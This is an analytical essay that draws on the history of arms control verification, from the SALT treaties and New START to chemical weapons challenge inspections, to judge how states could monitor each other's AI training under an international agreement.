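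A cheat might instead obstruct in less visible ways, such as delaying a visa or handing over an incomplete log. A pledge that treated only outright refusal as a breach would encourage this.

Iraq shows a different danger, which is that a government may sign the pledge but go on refusing inspections because it still believes that inspectors will help its enemies. The pledge makes a refusal more informative only if it leads honest states to refuse less often. Outsiders who wrongly assumed that it had done so would put the chance of cheating after a refusal at 64% when the correct figure was still 31%. Even if 64% were correct, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the state was honest, so the refusal would justify demanding an explanation or another form of access but would be weak grounds for an attack.

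### Strains and supports

The promise would be under the most strain if one power suddenly took the lead, because obstructing would then bring a larger gain and the race would be expected to end sooner. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says "all bets are off" if an agreement starts during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Technical limits that normally hold for a year might then fail much sooner.

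A military crisis makes each side more afraid of what inspectors will report. Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty's transparency arrangements a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. But arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones, according to a survey of past cases in War on the Rocks.

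Fear of espionage lowers the value of cooperation even when nobody is cheating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists Western worries about Chinese spying and Chinese objections to American chip controls among the main obstacles to an AI agreement. The further curbs of November 2026 must have strengthened those objections. Companies may resist too, as the American pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets.

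A change of government could bring in leaders who feel no attachment to their predecessors' promise, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* points out that American parties also compete for power every four years. But according to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can also make arms control possible.

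A shared accident may support the promise more than any other condition, because it makes the danger immediate for both governments, as Chernobyl did before the two nuclear conventions. An AI accident would help less if the two sides blamed each other for it, as the United States and China did over COVID-19.

Roughly equal strength, or parity, also tends to help, since neither side then expects to win easily or fears that inspections will keep it in second place. Vaynman and Volpe note that many scholars consider parity essential, and that China has seemed unwilling to discuss arms control until it catches up. A clear American lead can also reduce Washington's interest in a deal. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow AI development alone, on the grounds that only it can produce a frontier model. A government that accepted this reasoning would see less need to bargain for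 access to Chinese data centres.

Mutual access gives each state something to lose. If China shut out American inspectors, it would expect to lose access to American data centres, and the same would be true in reverse. Equal access may still harm one state more than the other. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War the United States favoured inspections because it thought its open society already gave much away, while the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them. The Chinese state also publishes less about itself than the American state, so the same number of visits to each country could harm China more.

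## Have great powers kept promises not to interfere with monitoring?

The United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1972 not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites, and they mostly kept that promise. But they argued for much of the next two decades about a companion promise not to hide weapons from the satellites. Monitoring equipment on a state's own soil is easier to disrupt than satellites are. In 2019, four Russian stations that help monitor the nuclear test ban stopped sending data just after an accident at a missile test.

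### The clauses of 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with two agreements. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and an Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers.

Article XII of the ABM Treaty lets each side use national technical means to check the other's compliance. Each side promises "not to interfere with" the other's means and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The Interim Agreement, reprinted in Aerospace Corporation (2021), contains the same promises.

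Two limits in the ABM Treaty's wording matter for AI. The treaty protects only monitoring that is consistent with international law, so it does not cover a spy inside a missile factory. Its ban on concealment does not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

Both governments had reasons to accept this. Sidney Graybeal, a former American arms control official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Moscow regarded secrecy as a national asset (*Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would need. Satellites offered a way to check without inspectors, and Graybeal said that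 better American monitoring had made the SALT agreements possible. From about 1966, American planners had turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because launchers were easier to see.

The Soviet Union gained the same protection for its satellites, and no foreigners would enter its missile bases. The United States probably needed the clause more, because the Soviet Union was more secretive.

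According to Garwin and Sagdeev in *Verification of Compliance with the ABM Treaty*, the ABM Treaty set the precedent of openly accepting such monitoring and banning interference with it. SALT II (1979), the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987), START I (1991) and New START (2010) all repeated the ban. But each promise lasted only as long as the treaty that contained it. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, six months after giving notice, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1972). New START expired in February 2026.

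### Nets and shelters

The 1972 agreements came with a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides discussed complaints in private. A State Department report, printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, describes how the commission handled several disputes over concealment.

In early 1977 American analysts saw a large net over a missile silo at a Soviet test range. Washington objected that the net could hide an increase in the silo's size, which the Interim Agreement limited. Moscow replied that the agreement did not apply to this activity, but later removed the net.

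The Soviet side also had a complaint, the only one that Graybeal considered legitimate. From 1973, American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres). Four to twelve silos were covered at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The United States said the shelters were only for keeping out the weather. In 1977 it decided to make them almost 50% smaller. The Soviet side still objected, and the United States stopped using them in May 1979.

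Neither government had to admit a violation in these cases. Privacy also helped because, Graybeal said, officials could raise an ambiguous sighting without outsiders immediately concluding that the other side had cheated. The concessions also involved little sacrifice, since neither side gave up a weapon. The account comes from an administration that wanted the Senate to approve SALT II and so had a reason to present the record favourably.

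### Encrypted missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios data about its performance to the ground. A rival can intercept these signals, called telemetry, but can't read them if the country testing the missile encrypts them.

In July 1978 the Soviet Union encoded the data (telemetry) from missile tests over the Pacific. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* linked this to SALT I's guarantee against interference with monitoring, but those 1972 agreements did not mention telemetry. That December, the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, tried to settle the matter for SALT II.

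Gromyko accepted that the new wording would create an obligation, and said the commission could consider disputes about it. He had not yet expressly acknowledged that withholding telemetry could impede verification, according to Vance (1978), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*. The next day Vance told him that the July encryption would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" this, according to Vance (1978), in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, but his silence is weak evidence that he agreed. The press report *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* describes further encoding, in tests of the SS-18 missile.

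The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification". It also allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile could count as new if its throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, differed by more than 5% from that of an existing type. Telemetry that revealed throw-weight therefore mattered for verification, while other telemetry might reveal only military secrets. But the treaty did not list which telemetry was needed for verification.

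The United States could not have proved a breach without explaining what it could not read. Soviet officials reportedly asked for this information, and the United States refused because answering would have exposed the limits of its listening equipment. An American officer who opposed SALT II calls this a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*.

The United States never ratified SALT II, but states that have signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. On that basis, the White House (1984) found that Soviet encryption had violated a legal obligation until 1981. That year, the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty, but both sides said they would respect its terms. The White House therefore treated encryption after that point as a breach of a political commitment.

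The Soviet Union continued to claim full compliance, according to the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985). One Soviet commissioner reportedly denied concealing data and said neither side had strict obligations under an unratified treaty.

American opinion was divided. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* claimed that the Soviet Union had encrypted more than 90% of the data from tests of one new missile, the SS-X-25. The Federation of American Scientists thought that few, if any, of the violations Washington alleged could be proven, because some treaty provisions were ambiguous and the evidence was inconclusive. The encryption itself was hard to dispute, so the argument was mainly about its effect, and the treaty did not say how much difficulty counted as impeding verification. By December 1985 the White House said that nearly three years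 of tests had given it convincing evidence that the missile, by then called the SS-25, was a forbidden second new type. Encryption had evidently not prevented verification, though it may have made it slower and less certain.

START I, signed in 1991, largely removed the question of whether encrypting missile-test data impeded verification. It required both sides to broadcast the data unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and to hand over recordings. This was easier to check than a rule based on encryption's effects, because a listener can tell whether a signal is encrypted without explaining why its contents matter.

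### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned.

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was ten storeys high, and builders had been working on it for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. The White House concluded in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. A year later, Reagan called it a violation without that qualification in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*.

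Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, but they knew privately that this was false. Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms control specialist, wrote in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. George Washington University has published his note.

Evidence also came from outside the two governments. In April 1987 a magazine published a picture from a Swedish company, Space Media Network, that appeared to support the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Later that year the Soviet authorities let American visitors tour the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* called this a possible way of admitting a mistake without saying anything.

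Moscow then offered to dismantle the radar if Washington agreed to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The United States said at a 1988 meeting in Geneva that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. It also considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

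In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar was an "open violation". He said the decision to dismantle it had brought complaints, apparently from the military, but would open the way to a strategic arms agreement (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, 1989).

The Soviet Union broke a limit on radars but did not stop American satellites from finding the breach. The episode therefore supports the case for protected monitoring, though it also shows that such monitoring can work slowly. The satellites took several years to find an enormous building, and the Soviet government took another six to admit what it was. Detection alone did not lead to the admission, which came only under Soviet leaders who wanted better relations with the West.

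### The monitoring stations in 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a Russian missile test near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear engineers and released radioactive material. Russia hosts seven stations that detect radioactive particles for the organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The two nearest, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August. Two more, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August.

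Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues", according to The Fiji Times. There was reason to suspect otherwise, because Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out that Russia's defence ministry ran both the stations and the missile test. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's engine, The Moscow Times (2019) reports. Airborne particles could have contained clues to its design.

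Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considers whether coincidence could explain the silence. As an illustration, if each of the seven stations were out of order 5% of the time and their faults were unrelated, the chance of at least four being out of order on a given day would be about 1 in 5,000. But if the stations share a network, one fault could silence several of them, which is roughly what Russia said had happened.

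The timing is also inconclusive. A simulation showed radioactive particles reaching Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo at about the time each station stopped transmitting, but Bilibino was outside the simulated area. DW reported that Bilibino and Peledui, another station that had gone offline, later resumed transmitting. Deliberate interference seems likely, but no one has proved it.

Russia could also say that it had broken no binding rule. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have signed but not ratified it. The treaty's ban on interfering with the monitoring network or with national technical means is therefore not yet in effect. Russia had ratified the treaty by 2019 (it withdrew its ratification in 2023), but its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary.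 The accident at Nyonoksa was also not a nuclear test explosion, which is what the network exists to detect.

Four international stations had already detected an event that coincided with the explosion, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia's Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion*, so the monitors' silence did not hide it. But the missing samples could have provided more information about what had exploded.

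### Why satellites fared better

Satellites had several advantages over the stations in Russia. Both superpowers operated them, so each risked losing its own if it attacked the other's. A satellite's owner would usually notice if someone blinded or jammed it. And a satellite could pass over a country without anyone there having to open a gate, issue a visa or switch on a transmitter.

Great powers have mostly, but not always, kept their promises not to interfere with monitoring. The Heritage Foundation accused Moscow of jamming American monitoring satellites, but the White House's public findings in January 1984 included encryption and not jamming. Governments keep many satellite problems secret, so the absence of an incident from the public record doesn't prove that it didn't happen.

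China was not a party to the SALT or START treaties, so the record of those treaties is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat such a promise. In 2006 the head of the agency that runs American spy satellites confirmed that a Chinese laser had illuminated one of them but had not materially damaged its ability to collect information. No treaty in force between China and the United States prohibited this.

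### Which advantages carry over to AI?

The table shows whether the satellites' advantages would hold for four things a Verifier might watch. The entries are inferences from the arms control record and what is known about monitoring AI.

| What the Verifier watches | Do both sides have the means? | Would interference be noticed? | Can the check work from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Yes, with satellites | Usually, if someone jams a satellite or covers a known site | Yes for the building, no for what its chips compute |
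| Chip shipments | Unequally, since American firms and their partners supply most advanced chips | Often not, because smuggling leaves few traces | Partly, through factories and sellers in other countries |
| Power use | Partly, through heat and visible equipment | Yes if a meter goes silent, less surely if it gives false readings | Only as a rough estimate |
| Software and training runs | No | No, because there is no outside signal to lose | No |

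Large data centres are the closest AI equivalent to missile silos, because satellites can see both. The United States and China could promise not to jam each other's satellites or disguise large new sites, and each could check much of the other's compliance without entering its territory.

The comparison with Krasnoyarsk is less encouraging. The radar's position and direction were enough to make it a violation, and both were visible from above, but a data centre that breaks a limit on training may look exactly like one that obeys it. Detection could also come too late. Several years passed before a satellite found the radar, while a 1 MW site could complete the 10²⁴ FLOP run in the earlier example within a month.

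Chip shipments lack the balance that protected satellites. The US government can learn a good deal from Nvidia and from companies in partner countries, but it knows less about chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers. The Chinese government has little comparable access to American supply chains. A mutual promise to leave shipping records alone would therefore protect unequal amounts of information. It would also have to allow for ordinary commercial secrecy, which companies in both countries practise without intending to cheat.

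A promise modelled on the one from 1972 could protect satellite monitoring of power use, such as detecting heat from cooling equipment. More precise readings have to come from meters that the host or its electricity companies control. These meters are more like the Russian stations than like satellites, because a broken meter and a disconnected one may look the same from abroad.

The old clauses are hardest to apply to software. Soviet missiles had to broadcast telemetry to Soviet engineers, so American receivers could pick it up, but a training run doesn't need to send anything outside the building. Operators also routinely encrypt data to keep out thieves, so a ban on encryption that "impedes verification" would revive the SALT II dispute and make it harder to resolve. An exception for current practices, like the one in the 1972 texts, would permit most of what hides a training run today,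 including walls, private networks and encrypted storage.

A promise only to leave monitoring alone would therefore protect very little for software, because the host would first have to create the evidence with the logs and recording devices described earlier. Daley warns that better analysis of such records can also reveal more about matters unrelated to the check.

Once installed, these devices would be as vulnerable to interference by their host as the stations at Dubna and Kirov were. When those Russian stations stopped transmitting in 2019, instruments elsewhere had already recorded the explosion. If a recording device inside a data centre failed during a training run, there might be no instrument outside the host's control to record the run.

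## Have great powers let inspectors onto their own territory?

Great powers have let foreign inspectors onto their territory, but mostly at agreed places and for a fixed number of visits a year. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces 328 times under the New START treaty before the visits stopped in 2020. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a much broader right to have inspectors sent almost anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but no state appears to have used it.

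### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Instruments could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from a distance, but underground tests were harder to detect. Goodby, an American official who worked on the talks, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the sensors of the time could not reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. A small explosion in a large cavern might not register at all. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

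By the end of 1962 the United States had reduced its request from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, according to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. By April 1963 the American request was down to seven, against a Soviet offer of three, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

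Part of the dispute may have been a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four inspections might be enough, but Dean told Kennedy he had mentioned only eight to ten. A Soviet contact later claimed that Kennedy's science adviser had also named two or three. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, the contact said Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected three inspections.

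Moscow feared that inspectors would spy, so Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions while they travelled to a site, as long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might occur near a secret defence installation, but thought the two sides could work something out. Khrushchev was not persuaded. In July he compared the Americans to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone, the American envoy Averell Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

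The American and British governments feared small tests that they could not identify. When Soviet negotiators pointed out that the West had detected a recent underground explosion, the British ambassador answered that it had been large, about 50 kilotons. He was worried about explosions of less than five kilotons, or even two.

The number of inspections mattered because it changed the odds of catching a secret test. If 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding a single test and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 50% with three inspections and 81% with seven. This example is illustrative, and real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors. But the figures suggest that neither quota could rule out a single test, though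 seven inspections would have deterred a series of tests noticeably better than three. Daley considers both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

The sides also disagreed about what to settle first when American, British and Soviet officials met privately in January 1963. The Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on the quota and the number of automatic earthquake-monitoring stations, then work out the details. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, wanted to know how an inspection would work before he accepted a number. He asked what a quota would be worth if political conditions prevented inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. Semyon Tsarapkin, one of the Soviet negotiators, thought the Americans were using technical questions to push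 the number up. The Soviet Union ended the talks on 31 January, after ten meetings, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

On 15 July Khrushchev told Harriman that he would no longer accept even one inspection. In August the three governments signed a test ban that did not cover underground tests.

A compromise on five inspections might still have failed in Washington. Goodby reports that the CIA doubted whether anyone could verify a complete ban. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, opposed any treaty that did not allow small tests.

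Soviet policy changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1986 the Soviet Union and 34 other states adopted the Stockholm Document, a set of political commitments on military activities in Europe. It required each state to accept up to three inspections a year of military activities in its part of the zone the document covered, with no right of refusal. Khrushchev had offered the same number for a more sensitive purpose. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles brought American inspectors to Soviet missile bases for the first time. Those inspections continued until 2001, when the period set in the treaty ended.

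### New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged a database of their weapons, notified each other of changes, and used inspections to check this information, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. They exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. For example, the United States sent one whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours.

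Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. The inspectors named the base only after they had landed. At a missile base, they then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

Both sides made full use of this arrangement. Each country made 18 visits a year for nine years and two more in early 2020, for a combined total of 328. They stopped the visits in March 2020 because of COVID-19.

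The visits never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection, which the treaty allowed in exceptional cases. Russia complained that Western visa and flight restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission the day before it was due to begin.

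On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Ukrainian drones had struck a base for Russian nuclear bombers the previous December, and Putin accused the West of helping. The United States called the suspension unlawful. It then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors from its bases, the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports.

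Russia said it would keep to the limits anyway, and it seems mostly to have done so. American reports found no large-scale activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this assessment came from national technical means. Russia breached the treaty by refusing inspectors, but its refusal was not evidence of a large secret build-up, much as in the Iraqi case.

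New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, without verification, but Trump never formally accepted. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). The next day, the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for early talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Washington wanted China to take part and China refused.

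Six months later a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

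On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration set no timetable, and the leaders announced no arms control talks. Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

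Binding law did not keep the inspections going once Russia saw the United States as close to a participant in a war against it. The inspections ended in stages. Both sides first accepted a pause, then Russia used an exemption that the treaty allowed, and finally it openly declared a suspension. At each stage Russia could give a reason that was at least partly legal or practical. An AI pledge that allowed open-ended pauses would face the same danger, since a government could make a reasonable interruption permanent without ever announcing a change of policy.

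Reciprocity helped only while relations between the United States and Russia were tolerable. When Russia stopped complying, the United States withheld access in return, so neither side could inspect the other. Losing access did not bring Russia back into compliance, probably because it already valued inspecting American sites less than keeping its own sites secret.

The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will soon visit one another's nuclear sites. It proposes an agreement under which states would use national or commercial satellites to count missile launchers and bombers. Satellites would help much less with checks on AI training.

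### The voluntary nuclear offers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material, but doesn't require this of the five nuclear powers it recognizes. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage. In 1967, during the treaty negotiations, the United States and Britain offered to open their own civil nuclear plants to inspection, and the other three nuclear powers later made similar offers. The American agreement took effect in 1980 and the Chinese one in 1989.

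Under these "voluntary offer" agreements, a government gives the IAEA a list of facilities, and the agency decides which ones to inspect. The American offer covers all nuclear facilities except those with "direct national security significance". China offers only the civil facilities it chooses. The American list contains hundreds of sites, far more than the Chinese list.

The two agreements differ less than they appear to, because the United States decides what counts as significant for national security and can take a site off its list. Both agreements exclude the weapons complex, so inspectors can't use them to determine how many bombs either country is making, which the agreements were not designed to do.

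Each country has also signed an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information. The American protocol, which took effect in 2009, is broader. It includes the standard terms used for other countries, such as visits to places that hold no nuclear material, but lets the United States exclude any activity, site or information for national security reasons. China's protocol, which took effect in 2002, mainly requires reports on its nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that do not have nuclear weapons.

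The IAEA makes little use of the offers. In recent years it has usually picked no more than a few sites in each country. In the United States its regular inspections have concentrated on plutonium stored at Savannah River in South Carolina. In China they have included an enrichment plant in Shaanxi province that uses Russian centrifuges. The agency has a limited budget, and there is little point in checking whether a state that already has nuclear weapons is diverting civil material to make more.

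These agreements have lasted for decades, including periods of severe tension, but this is weak evidence that great powers tolerate inspection, because the host controls the list and can remove anything it considers sensitive. For AI, an offer modelled on China's would let a government choose which data centres to open. One modelled on the American agreement would at least require the government to name what it was excluding, though outsiders could not easily check whether the exclusions were honest. Neither would help inspectors find a forbidden training run at a military site.

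Still, the offers gave the inspected countries and the IAEA practice working together. They also eased a complaint about fairness. The same complaint could easily arise again if the United States and China asked smaller AI powers to accept checks they refused themselves.

### Inspections at short notice

The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the year it took effect. Its inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), have made hundreds of routine visits to declared sites in China and have also visited the United States regularly. The convention limits how often they can visit. For ordinary chemical plants, the limit is at most 20 inspections a year in any one country.

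Routine visits cover declared sites, but any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site that another member has not declared. The request must name the state and the point of entry, describe the size and type of the site, and explain the suspected violation, according to the treaty text reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Time | What happens | What the host may do |
|---|---|---|
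| Within 12 hours of the request | The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection | Object, but not vote |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The OPCW tells the host which site they will visit | Prepare the site |
| Up to 24 hours after landing | The inspectors check the host's location data and wait for transport | Propose a different boundary for the site |
| Up to 36 hours after landing | The host takes them to the boundary | Negotiate over the boundary for up to 72 hours more |
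| Up to 108 hours after landing | The host must give them access inside the boundary | Protect secrets through managed access |
| The next 84 hours | They inspect the site | Agree to extend the visit |

Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members. Members may vote to stop one only if they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, so an accused state that wants to block it has half a day to win over 31 members. The test-ban treaty, which is not in force, has the opposite rule, requiring at least 30 of its council's 51 members to vote for an on-site inspection.

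The convention's drafters also anticipated slower kinds of obstruction. Members must issue visas in advance that are valid for at least two years and allow repeated entry. A state can strike individual inspectors off the list, but not after it has learned that an inspection is coming. (The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 also set a deadline for access.)

Once inside, inspectors work under managed access. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present, or have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of seeing all of them. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way, so a flat refusal would break the rules even if the host had a genuine secret to protect.

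The timetable suits chemicals better than it would suit AI. Even with the shortest notice, a host can take five days between learning which site the inspectors want to see and letting them in. The convention partly makes up for this by requiring the host to record every vehicle that leaves the site from 12 hours after the inspectors land, and by letting the inspectors watch the exits once they reach the site. A truck carrying away a chemical reactor would attract attention, and traces of a nerve agent can remain in drains and on walls. In five days, a data centre's operator could finish the three-day training run in the earlier example, and could also erase the centre's logs without any vehicle leaving the site.

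### Why has nobody asked for one?

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years, though there have been opportunities. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for one. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia and invited OPCW experts to test samples in England, but did not request an inspection of Russian laboratories. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that a Syrian helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a building in Douma in April 2018, killing about 43 people, and describes a challenge inspection there as "uncharted territory".

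One explanation is that states have found easier ways to get answers. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, thinks the OPCW has successfully managed a range of cases in which members fell short of their duties, using informal clarifications, technical assistance missions and council decisions with specific targets. This explanation works well for late or incomplete declarations but less well for deliberate violations, such as keeping a secret stockpile, because a government hiding one has little reason to clarify anything.

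Another explanation is that requesting an inspection is risky for the accuser. If inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent, although it may have moved the evidence. The accuser might also have to reveal how it learned about the site, as with the encrypted missile tests. And the accused could respond by demanding an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's country. These risks may explain American caution over Iran, but the evidence is circumstantial, because governments seldom publish their reasons for not making a request.

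A more favourable view is that the threat of inspection alone deters cheating, so the right has succeeded without anyone using it. Syria is a difficult case for this view, since its government used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. The threat may still have deterred other states, but a record without any inspections can't show whether it did.

The long disuse of challenge inspections probably makes the problem worse. OPCW staff know the procedure from rehearsals, but governments have no experience of a real inspection. After so long, a request would look like a grave accusation even if the evidence justified only a closer look. An AI agreement could reduce this stigma by including a few random inspections every year, since being chosen at random wouldn't imply suspicion.

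### The president's right to refuse

The convention gives a host no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The law also forbids sending inspection samples to laboratories abroad. If the owner of a private site does not consent, American officials need a warrant.

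No president appears to have used this power. If one did, the refusal would be legal under US law but would still breach the convention, because a state cannot use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty.

Supporters of the provision could argue that a president needs a last resort if managed access cannot protect a secret, for example at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Critics at the time feared that other countries would copy the provision. The word "may" sets a low standard, because almost any visit to a defence site may pose some threat. An American president who objected to a challenge inspection also would not need to persuade 31 members of the OPCW's council.

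If an AI pledge needed a law to bind companies, that law could include a similar exception. Congress would probably have more reason to demand one for AI, because the same data centres may serve companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies. A foreign government should therefore look at the implementing law as well as the pledge. China's leaders could refuse an inspection without having such an exception in law, so comparing the two countries' statutes would not show which was more likely to refuse.

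### What lasting access had in common

The table compares the main cases. "Practised" means that inspectors and hosts had carried out the visits often enough for them to become routine.

| Arrangement | Reciprocal? | Scope | Yearly quota? | Practised? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban inspections, 1963 | Yes, as proposed | Sites of suspicious tremors | Disputed | No | Never began |
| New START | Yes, between two rivals | Declared nuclear forces | 18 each | Yes | Nine full years, then refusal |
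| Voluntary nuclear offers | No, the IAEA does the checking | Civil sites that the host lists | No fixed number | Yes, at a few sites | Still in force |
| Routine chemical inspections | Yes, for all members | Declared plants and stocks | Yes | Yes | Still in use |
| Challenge inspections | Yes, for all members | Almost anywhere | No | Only in exercises | Never requested |

The access that great powers gave year after year tended to be narrow and predictable. The host knew where inspectors could go and what they could look at. Under New START and the routine chemical inspections, it also knew how often they could come, and its rivals had to accept inspections on the same terms. Only the voluntary offers lasted without reciprocity, and they exposed very little.

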